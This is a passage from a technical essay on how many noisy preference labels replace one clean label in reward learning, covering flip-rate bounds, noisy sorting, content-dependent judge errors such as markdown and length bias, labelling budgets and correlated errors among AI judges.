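The theory of reward learning arrives at the same ratio. In their paper on robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a policy with d adjustable weights, trained on n labels with a loss that corrects for a known flip rate. They prove that the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of the order of

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

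The shortfall is of order √(d/n) with n clean labels and √(d/N)/(1 − 2ε) with N noisy ones. Setting the two equal and squaring both sides gives N = n/(1 − 2ε)².

The proof requires the true rewards to stay within fixed limits and the answers in the dataset to vary in every feature that the reward depends on. If all the answers are equally polite, for instance, no number of labels will reveal how much people value politeness. The bound also contains a constant that grows rapidly as the possible reward gaps widen. Dividing the noisy bound by the clean one cancels this constant, but the result equals the true ratio only if both upper bounds are equally tight.

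A lower bound is therefore useful here too. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, studied labels that annotators flip on purpose. With a known probability, each person's answer is reversed before it leaves their hands, so that nobody who sees the dataset can be sure what that person preferred. Rewritten in terms of the flip rate, their theorem shows that the squared error of any estimate of a linear reward is at least of the order of

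(d/n) × (1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²),

and they construct a loss that reaches this order. As ε approaches one half, the expression grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so here too no method can avoid the steep rise in the number of labels. At low error rates the theorem implies much less. When ε is 10%, the term in brackets is only 1.016, far below the 1.56 in the table, and the stronger guarantee comes from Polyanskiy and Wu.

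### Lopsided pairs need many more labels

The derivation of the ratio assumed that a clean label is about as unpredictable as a coin toss, which is false for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 99% of people prefer A. Among 1,000 clean labels, about 10 favour B, and the size of the reward gap has to be inferred from that small number. If the classifier flips 10% of the labels, about 108 favour B, and 99 of those are errors. The number of labels for B then varies by about 10 from one dataset to the next, which is as large as the number of real dissenters.

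*Fisher information* makes this precise. It measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, in the sense that the best estimate from n observations has a variance of about 1 divided by n times the information. In the Bradley–Terry model, a clean label carries p(1 − p) of information about the reward gap, where p is the probability that a clean label favours A. A noisy label carries (1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)²/(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability after flips. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of noisy labels per clean label:

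1 + ε(1 − ε) / ((1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)).

For a toss-up pair, where p is one half, this reduces to 1/(1 − 2ε)². It rises as the pair becomes more lopsided.

| Error rate ε | p = 50% | p = 75% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.75 | 2.56 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 3.37 | 5.94 | 46 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 8.00 | 15.6 | 134 |

Even these figures overstate the value of noisy labels, because they assume that the learner knows ε and allows for it, which an ordinary fit does not.

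For a dataset with many kinds of pairs, the overall ratio of noisy to clean labels depends on what is being estimated. For example, a reward might have a single unknown weight, and the dataset might have equal numbers of pairs on which 60%, 90% and 99% of people agree. The weight scales all the reward gaps, so pairs with wide gaps provide a good deal of the information about it. Adding up the information from the three kinds of pairs gives a ratio of 3.3 at an error rate of 10%, about twice the 1.56 that the simple formula gives.

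Lopsided pairs are much less of a problem if the learner only needs to know which answer is better. When 99% of people prefer one answer, a single clean label identifies it with 99% probability. At an error rate of 10%, the majority of five noisy labels identifies it with 98.9% probability. Ordering this pair therefore takes about 5 noisy labels for each clean one, compared with 15 for measuring its gap.

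### Sorting with noisy comparisons

Sorting is a task for which researchers know the exact price of noise. Imagine that someone wants to rank n answers from best to worst, and that a clean comparison always names the better of two. Sorting then takes about n log₂ n comparisons. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that if each comparison is wrong with probability ε, independently of all the others, the number rises by a factor of

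1/I(ε) + 1/((1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε)),

where I(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). For long lists, this many comparisons are enough to recover the whole order with near certainty, and no method can manage with fewer.

The first term is the number of comparisons needed to learn the ordering of n items, which contains about n log₂ n bits, when each noisy comparison conveys at most I(ε) bits. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) had already established this term as a lower limit. The second term is the number of comparisons needed to check that each item belongs above its neighbour, with enough certainty that all n neighbouring pairs are likely to be right. Gu and Xu showed that comparisons used for one of these tasks cannot also be used for the other, so the two terms must be added.

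| Error rate ε | First term | Second term | Comparisons per clean comparison | 1/(1 − 2ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 3.60 | 0.83 | 4.43 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 8.42 | 2.05 | 10.47 | 6.25 |

The simple ratio changes with the error rate in roughly the right way, but it is too low by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 at these error rates. The factor approaches 1.73 as the error rate ε approaches one half. Sorting 1,000 answers takes about 10,000 clean comparisons, or about 44,000 comparisons at an error rate of 20%.

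Reaching these numbers requires a method that chooses each query based on the labels so far. Wang, Ghaddar and their co-authors point out that an ordinary sorting method fails on long lists if it takes a majority vote over a fixed number of repeats of each comparison. At an error rate of 10%, a majority vote of five is still wrong 0.9% of the time. That leaves about 85 mistakes in the 10,000 comparisons needed to sort 1,000 answers, and a perfect ranking, unlike an average, cannot tolerate any.

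### The argument that more queries compensate

These results support the argument that engineers can make up for a classifier's errors by collecting more labels. If the error rate is ε, they would need at least 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, and a few times more than that if many pairs are lopsided or the task is exacting. The argument rests on six premises.

1. The error rate is below one half. The ratio grows without limit as ε approaches one half, and a classifier that is right 51% of the time already needs 2,500 labels to replace one clean label. Beyond one half, extra labels only make the learner more certain of the wrong preference.

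2. Errors do not depend on the content of the query. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which deserve the label "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of cases and has an error rate of 60%, and the second makes up 90% and has an error rate of 48%. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, which is less than half. Yet the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, and a rule that says "no" to the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so more labels make the wrong rule more certain to win. If an adversary chooses the errors, matters are worse still. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts random flips, which learners can overcome to reach any accuracy, with adversarial ones, where the share of corrupted examples sets a floor under the learner's own error.

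3. Each query brings a fresh error. Gu and Xu's count assumes that asking the same question again gives an independent answer. If a method may compare each pair only once, or if a repeat always returns the same mistake, they note that recovering the exact order becomes impossible at any error rate above zero. An approximate order is still within reach when errors are rare.

4. The learner averages errors and does not memorise them. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes an algorithm that breaks this premise. It starts with every possible condition for a "yes" and deletes each one that some "yes" example violates. A single mislabelled example can delete a correct condition, and no later example restores it. Learners that rely on frequencies in large samples avoid this. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels,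 as if they were clean, is close to the best possible strategy. Its practical version fits only a linear classifier, on top of image features learned without labels, which leaves little capacity for memorising individual mistakes.

5. The use of the reward tolerates shrunken gaps. More labels do not undo the shrinkage, so any use that depends on the sizes of the gaps also needs a training loss that corrects for the flips.

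6. Enough useful queries exist at an affordable price. Noisy labels save money only if each costs less than (1 − 2ε)² of the price of a clean one, which is 36% at an accuracy of 80% and 4% at an accuracy of 60%. The queries also have to be informative. Further labels on pairs that everyone judges alike say little about the size of the gap, and further labels on answers that never differ in some feature say nothing about how much people value it.

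## Errors that depend on what is being judged

The claim that extra labels make up for errors assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is rarely true of real classifiers. For example, many AI judges favour answers with headings and bullet points, and hurried annotators make more mistakes on long texts. Some of these patterns only raise the number of labels needed, while others make the learned reward wrong however many labels engineers collect.

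### Unequal error rates in pointwise labels

The mildest departure is a classifier that makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a share p of people would call an answer good, the expected share of "good" labels is

FPR + J · p,

where FPR is the false positive rate and J is Youden's J, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the FPR. A positive J preserves the order of the answers. If J is zero, every answer receives the same share of "good" labels. If J is negative, the order is reversed, and training on the labels pushes a policy towards worse answers.

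Accuracy can be a poor guide to J. When only 5% of answers are good, a classifier that calls every answer bad is 95% accurate, but its J is zero. When 10% of answers are good, a classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 60% labels fewer than half of the answers correctly, but its J is 0.35 and it preserves the order.

Unequal rates move the cutoff between good and bad. An answer receives more "good" labels than "bad" ones when p exceeds (½ − FPR)/J. This cutoff is 43% for a lenient classifier with rates of 90% and 20%, and 83% for a strict one with rates of 60% and 2%. Engineers who know the rates can correct for this. When the rates are unknown, *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that noisy labels may not determine the best cutoff, even if the rates are the same for every answer. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy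 Label Learning* (2023), three noisy labels per answer are enough to identify the rates when there are two classes and the errors in the three labels are independent.

### Random order makes one-sided errors symmetric

In pairwise labels, one-sided errors often come from the order of the answers. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 55% when it comes second. Showing each pair in random order makes the error rate 30%, the average of the two, whichever answer is better, so the equivalence ratio is 6.25. The better answer still gets most of the labels, even though the judge is usually wrong when it comes second.

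Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a related result for datasets that already have labels. A reward model describes a pair by the gap r(A) − r(B), which changes sign when A and B trade places. The label changes sign too, so the loss stays the same. One can therefore randomly swap the answers in a finished dataset without affecting the training. After the swaps, both kinds of error have the same average rate,

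πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂,

where π is the share of pairs in which the first answer was originally better, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates when the first or the second answer is better. In their illustration, π is 80% and the two rates are 0% and 50%, so the average is 10%.

This average can hide large differences between pairs if the original order was related to the content. If engineers always show a newer chatbot's answer first, the judge with error rates of 5% and 55% will usually be wrong when the older chatbot did better. The answers have to be shuffled before the judge sees them, because swapping them afterwards still leaves each label favouring the same answer.

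A judge may favour an answer because of what it contains. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who systematically prefers answers from GPT-4 to those from the older GPT-3.5, regardless of quality. Swapping the answers' positions would not correct this bias, because the annotator would pick the GPT-4 answer in either position. Their theory assumes that error rates do not depend on content, and they leave errors that do to future work.

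### Two judges with the same accuracy

In a simplified example, two AI judges compare the same pairs of answers, and people agree unanimously on which answer in each pair is better. The better answer is the longer one in 80% of the pairs and the shorter one in the other 20%. Judge one errs on a random 20% of all pairs. Judge two errs on 10% of the pairs in which the better answer is longer and on 60% of those in which it is shorter.

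| | Share of pairs | Judge one: labels for the better answer | Judge two: labels for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Better answer is shorter | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| All pairs | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Both judges are 80% accurate, so the simple formula gives both an equivalence ratio of 2.78. But with unlimited labels, judge one's labels give the right order for every pair, while judge two's give the wrong order for a fifth of them. With 11 independent labels per pair, a majority of judge one's labels is wrong about 1% of the time. When the better answer is shorter, a majority of judge two's labels is wrong 75% of the time with 11 labels and 98% of the time with 101.

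Judge two also exaggerates the value of length. The longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, but judge two picks it in 84%, while judge one picks it in 68%. A reward model trained on judge two's labels would therefore teach a policy to write longer answers, even where people prefer short ones.

Judge two's labels still contain information about the shorter answers. The judge picks the longer answer 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, which gives a J of 0.3. Anyone who knew these rates could infer that the shorter answer was better when the longer one received 60% of the labels, but without the rates, that result looks like a mild preference for the longer answer.

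Pointwise labels have the same problem. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% on short answers, and rates of 95% and 25% on long ones, so J is 0.7 for both. It labels a short answer "good" 57% of the time if 60% of people would call it good, but it labels a long answer "good" 60% of the time if only 50% would. A positive J guarantees the correct order only among answers with the same error rates.

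### Why the labels cannot reveal the true reward

Without further assumptions, even a cleverer learner could not detect judge two's bias from the labels alone, because a different reward combined with a different pattern of errors would produce exactly the same labels.

To prove this, take any pair of answers, A and B. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, let ε_A be the probability that the judge flips a preference for A, and let ε_B be the probability that it flips a preference for B. The share of labels for A is

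q = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p).

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses this formula with rates that may differ from pair to pair. Any other share p′ strictly between 0 and 1 can then also give q. If p′ is larger than q, the rates ε_B = 0 and ε_A = 1 − q/p′ give q. If p′ is smaller than q, the rates ε_A = 0 and ε_B = (q − p′)/(1 − p′) do. Since the rates can be chosen this way for every pair, any Bradley–Terry reward is compatible with the observed shares.

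If the longer answer wins 60% of the labels, 60% of people may prefer it and the judge may make no errors. Alternatively, 80% of people may prefer the shorter answer, and the judge may flip half of their labels and none of the others. When labels are independent, the label shares determine the probability of every possible dataset, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. A learner that picks the longer answer with 95% probability in the first case will do the same in the second, where the shorter answer is right.

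The proof works even if the judge is better than chance on every pair. On each pair, only one of the two error rates is above zero, and that rate is below one, so J is positive.

In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) show that if the two error rates never add up to more than ρ, an ordinary fit to unlimited noisy labels makes at most 3ρ more mistakes, as a share of all cases, than a fit to unlimited clean ones. When ρ is 5%, the difference is at most 15 percentage points. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method's error stays proportional to the average noise rate, however large the dataset. Avoiding this error requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

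To estimate error rates that depend on the content being judged, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few clean labels, while *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a pair's error rate depends on features such as the length of the answers.

Adding more annotators does not remove a bias they share. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies annotators who each add a personal bonus to the reward of any answer with a certain attribute, such as being long. The paper proves that one can learn from the votes how the annotators' bonuses differ, but not their average. Suppose length has no real value and three annotators add bonuses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for it. They vote exactly as they would if length were really worth 1 and their bonuses were −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Since the votes are the same in both cases, someone has to decide how much the attribute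 should count.

Whether the reward includes a bonus that annotators share for an attribute has a large effect on the policy. Including a shared bonus of c multiplies the policy's odds of producing the attribute by e^(c/β). With c = 1 and β = 0.5, even odds become 7.4 to 1. In an experiment, Ferrara and colleagues signed answers with first names and simulated sixty annotators whose average bonus for the favoured kind of name was about 1. DPO raised the policy's probability of using such a name from 50% to 96%.

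### Close calls

Many classifiers fall between judge one and judge two, because they err more often on hard pairs but never mislabel any pair more than half the time. In Pan and colleagues' example of an easy pair, one reply moves an appointment to 2 p.m. although the user asked for 10 a.m. In their hard pair, one reply offers practical help and the other offers reassurance, so judges are more likely to miss the true preference.

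If both kinds of error are equally common on each pair and every error rate ε is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2ε varies from pair to pair but stays positive, so the errors do not change which answer wins most of the labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that a sufficiently flexible learner can then reach the best possible accuracy on clean labels by training on noisy ones. With a finite dataset, its excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times its excess error on noisy ones, where ε_max is the highest error rate on any pair. If ε_max is 40%, the multiplier is 5.

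The average error rate is a poor guide to how many noisy labels it takes to replace one clean label. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of labels for the easy half of the pairs and on 35% for the hard half. The average error rate is 20%, for which the simple formula gives 2.78 noisy labels per clean one. The actual number is about 1.2 for an easy pair and at least 11 for a hard one. Hard pairs already need more clean labels, and they also need more noisy labels to replace each clean one.

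A reward model that gives each answer a single score can rank two answers in the wrong order even when most labels on every pair favour the answer most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 86% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. A judge makes no errors on the first two pairs but errs on 40% of comparisons between A and C, so A wins only 58% of those. A's average share of wins is then 59%, while B's is 63%. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair ranks answers by these averages, so it puts B above A.

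If the error rate depends only on the reward gap and never rises as the gap widens, the answer with the higher reward still wins a larger share of labels on average. When A has a higher reward than B, it also has a larger lead, or a smaller deficit, against any third answer. Errors of this kind preserve that difference, so A wins a larger share of labels than B against every third answer, and it also wins most of the labels against B. Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for pointwise labels when errors are most common on answers that divide people evenly, with a further condition on how the two error rates differ.

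AI judges seem to be least reliable on close comparisons. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs from JudgeBench and repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order. When a judge's choice stayed the same, its original verdict was right on 60% to 69% of pairs. When the choice changed, the original verdict was right on only 47% to 51%. If a judge's choice on a pair always changes with the order, randomizing the order gives each answer half of the labels, so the labels on that pair are useless but do not favour the wrong answer.

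### Inconsistent human raters

Human errors can also bias labels in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two datasets with ratings on a scale up to 100. They compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

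The second figure overstates the error, because in four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. On the three pairs whose prompts had the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

Some contradictory ratings look random. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange, and concluded that in 25 of them the content gave the person no basis for a stable preference. Other contradictions depended on how a request was worded. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but gave a rating of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

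In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Extra ratings from the same mix of people would average out random contradictions, but not this difference in harm ratings.

The finding does not prove that the consistent raters are right. Part of the association may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Inconsistent raters would also be hard to screen out in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

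*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that temporary changes in raters' states could be another source of shared error. If many raters were affected in the same way at once, averaging might not cancel the effect.

### Position, style and length bias in AI judges

Position bias differs greatly between AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it affected at most 6% of verdicts by five current language models. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs, and the first summary in both orders on only one pair. Some published figures are too high because researchers took the judge's first word as its verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this overstates position bias, since some judges begin with something else. When the options are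 shown in random order, position bias mainly raises the number of labels needed.

Randomizing the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for a certain style or length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the two answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the other was plain prose. In another set, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other. The next table also converts each score into a share of labels, counting a tie as half a label for each answer.

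| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Labels for markdown | Bias towards length | Labels for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.24 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | −0.12 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.44 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | −0.04 | 48% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 88% corresponds to a reward bonus of 2.0. If this bonus simply adds to the reward gap between two answers, a plain answer wins most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels only when more than 88% of people prefer it. The judge would then reverse weaker majority preferences for plain answers, and collecting more of its labels would only confirm the reversal. The bonus may be smaller when one answer is obviously better, but these pairs could not test that.

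Some of the preference for markdown may not be an error, since people may find formatted text easier to read. On 30 of the pairs, two annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

Evidence that AI judges favor longer answers is more mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons they decided, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. The longer summaries may have been better, though. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) largely avoids this problem by using pairs that human annotators rated as ties. When the AI judges picked a winner in these pairs, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost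 no length bias in any of 21 judges on a common chatbot benchmark, but it used only one rubric and one measure of the bias.

Some judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's test, favour shorter answers, though Claude still identified when a longer answer was more complete. All five current models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed their verdicts more often than chance would explain when the better answer was lengthened. A good judge would usually have picked that answer already, so most of these changes were probably away from it. A correction that assumes every judge favours long answers would make the labels worse for judges that favour short ones.

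## Spending a budget on a better classifier, repeated queries or new ones

Engineers with a fixed labelling budget can pay for a more accurate classifier, ask the same queries again or ask new ones. If the classifier's errors are random flips, the equivalence ratio makes the first option easy to price. When a label costs c and the classifier has accuracy a, buying as much information as one clean label carries costs

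c / (2a − 1)².

The best classifier to buy is the one with the lowest price per label divided by (2p − 1)², where p is its accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 65% helps as much as collecting 2.25 times as many labels, while raising it from 90% to 95% helps only as much as collecting 1.27 times as many. A classifier that is right 90% of the time is worth up to four times the price per label of one that is right 70% of the time.

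The cost c has to include everything that a label requires, such as generating the two answers. Suppose a 70% accurate judge costs 1 cent per label and a 90% accurate one costs 5 cents. Counting only these fees, the equivalent of one clean label costs 6.3 cents with the 70% judge and 7.8 cents with the 90% judge. If each pair of answers also costs 2 cents to generate, these figures rise to 18.8 and 10.9 cents, making the 90% judge cheaper.

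A more expensive classifier is not always more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges assess 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. Two cheaper judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the human votes better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Han and Kim point out that the cheaper judges are therefore closer to the voters' tastes, but not necessarily more correct.

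Engineers can also get more accurate labels from a judge they already have. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used 3,349 human labels to fit a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's internal activations instead of its written verdict. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 75.3%, which is equivalent under the formula to having 1.6 times as many labels. Fine-tuning the whole judge on the same human labels lowered accuracy to 65.9%, and sampling more verdicts from a judge did not match the probe's gain.

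### Three votes on one pair or one vote on three

Suppose the budget covers three labels from a classifier that is right 80% of the time. If all three go to one pair, their majority is right 89.6% of the time and counts as 0.63 of a clean label. If they go to three new pairs, they count as 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 clean labels. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the 0.63 only to 0.66. Votes on one pair can't count as more than one clean label, however many there are, because they all measure the same preference.

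This comparison assumes that the three votes are readings of one person's preference. If three different people judge the pair and the reward model trains on all three labels instead of their majority, each label reflects a separate preference. The three labels then carry as much information about that pair's reward gap as the formula gives for three new pairs, but they cover only one pair.

Repeating queries becomes more attractive when pairs are more expensive to produce or labels are less accurate. The last column below gives a break-even cost for producing a pair, as a multiple of the cost of a label. Above that cost, three votes on each pair give more information for the money than one.

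| Accuracy of one vote | Accuracy of a majority of three | Clean labels' worth, majority of three | Clean labels' worth, three new pairs | Break-even cost of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.89 | 1.92 | 4.1 |

Generating another pair of chatbot answers costs very little, but running a pair of long robot trials may cost far more than labeling it. When no new pairs are available, the only way to use more labels is to repeat queries.

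Repeats can also be better if the learner memorises errors instead of averaging over them, as a large network can when it trains too long. A majority vote over the repeats removes some of those errors before training.

### What fixed-budget experiments found

*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) studies whether crowd workers should label more images once each or fewer images several times. Its method trains a model on the labels, estimates each worker's error rate from how often the worker disagrees with the model, and retrains the model with more weight on reliable workers. The paper proves a bound on the model's error for two classes and equally skilled workers whose errors do not depend on the image. If workers are right at least 82.5% of the time and there are enough labels, the bound is lowest with one label per image.

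That threshold is probably too high. With one label per image, the error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels needed to guarantee a given error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)⁴. In the simplest case, the number actually needed grows only as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the bound overstates the disadvantage of single labels.

In their experiments, single labels worked better even at much lower accuracies. In one test with ten image classes, only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed, so 28% of labels were right. One label per image still gave the lowest error for a fixed budget. The same was true with 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, a large image collection, and with 35,000 real annotations of everyday photographs.

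The result depends on the learning method, though. An older method estimates workers' skill only from their agreement with one another, so it cannot do this when each image has a single label. In the ten-class test, it improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Khetan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the choice between repeating labels and labeling new examples depended on the cost of new examples, the workers' accuracy and the flexibility of the classifier.

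*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared three ways to use 12,000 labels on language tasks. The first labels 12,000 examples once, and the second takes the majority of three labels on each of 4,000 examples. The third labels 10,000 examples once, trains a model on them, and collects two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model fits worst. The table shows scores averaged over the models tested.

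| Task | 12,000 examples, one label each | 4,000 examples, three labels each | 10,000 examples, extra labels on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat the majority vote on every task with every model. The advantage of targeted relabelling over single labels is less certain, because it is under one point and scores varied by at least about half a point between training runs. The choice of which examples to relabel clearly mattered, however, since in a test with one of the models, relabelling 1,000 random examples gave lower scores on all four tasks than using the whole budget on single labels.

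Later work on search engines supports a similar conclusion. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the number of relevant passages in the training data fixed and found that training on more search queries, with one passage each, produced better rankings than training on fewer queries with more passages each. Collecting one label per pair is also common for preference data, and *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of the four available annotations per comparison to imitate this practice.

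### When a repeat returns the same mistake

Taking a majority vote over repeated queries helps to the extent that their errors are independent. An automatic test that wrongly fails a piece of code will fail it every time, so a thousand repeats give no more information than one. Most classifiers fall between this extreme and complete independence.

The *correlation* ρ between the errors of two votes measures where a classifier lies. It is 0 when one error says nothing about the other, and 1 when the votes always err together. The average of k votes with correlation ρ has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single vote. The k votes therefore count as

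k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, ten votes count as 2.2, and no number of votes counts as more than 1/ρ, or 2.5.

AI judges usually give the same verdict when a query is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority, but on about 30% of the pairs the verdict never changed. Han and Kim had their judges assess 500 pairs three times. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent judge, gave the same verdict all three times on 81% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on every pair.

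In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Eleven repeats are therefore enough to find the verdict a judge gives most often, but that verdict can still be wrong.

Repeating a query helps more if the repeat changes whatever caused the error. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that four open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers switched places. Independent errors cannot explain this rate, because two independent votes on the same pair differ at most half the time. For judges with such a strong position bias, it makes sense to ask once in each order and discard the pair if the verdicts conflict. The judge from the previous section errs on 5% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 55% when it comes second. For that judge, querying one pair in both orders this way counts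 as 0.35 of a clean label, compared with 0.32 for querying two new pairs in random order, if the fit ignores the order.

Persistent errors do not by themselves reduce the value of new queries. If a judge always misreads the same 20% of pairs, and those pairs have nothing in common, its labels on new pairs are as useful as if it erred at random on each query. But if the misread pairs share a feature, the judge will make the same mistake on new pairs with that feature. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), a Llama 3.3 judge persistently misjudged answers to a set of geometry problems. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the choices substantially more accurate.

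### How often different AI judges make the same mistakes

If one judge repeats its mistakes, adding different judges may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

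On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the correlation was 0.44. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than its best member, which was right 95.5% of the time. Human annotators are more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence questions and two similar datasets are worth four to six independent votes.

Other studies find similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as 2.6 votes, although the panel still beat each of its members. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined three language models' verdicts on 84 cases that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

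Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer when a question has several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

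Some of the apparent shared error may come from the human votes used to measure it. Han and Kim found that three inexpensive judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each pair had only one vote, and if that voter made an odd choice, three good judges would all disagree with it. When Han and Kim averaged the votes to find which of two chatbots people preferred overall, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

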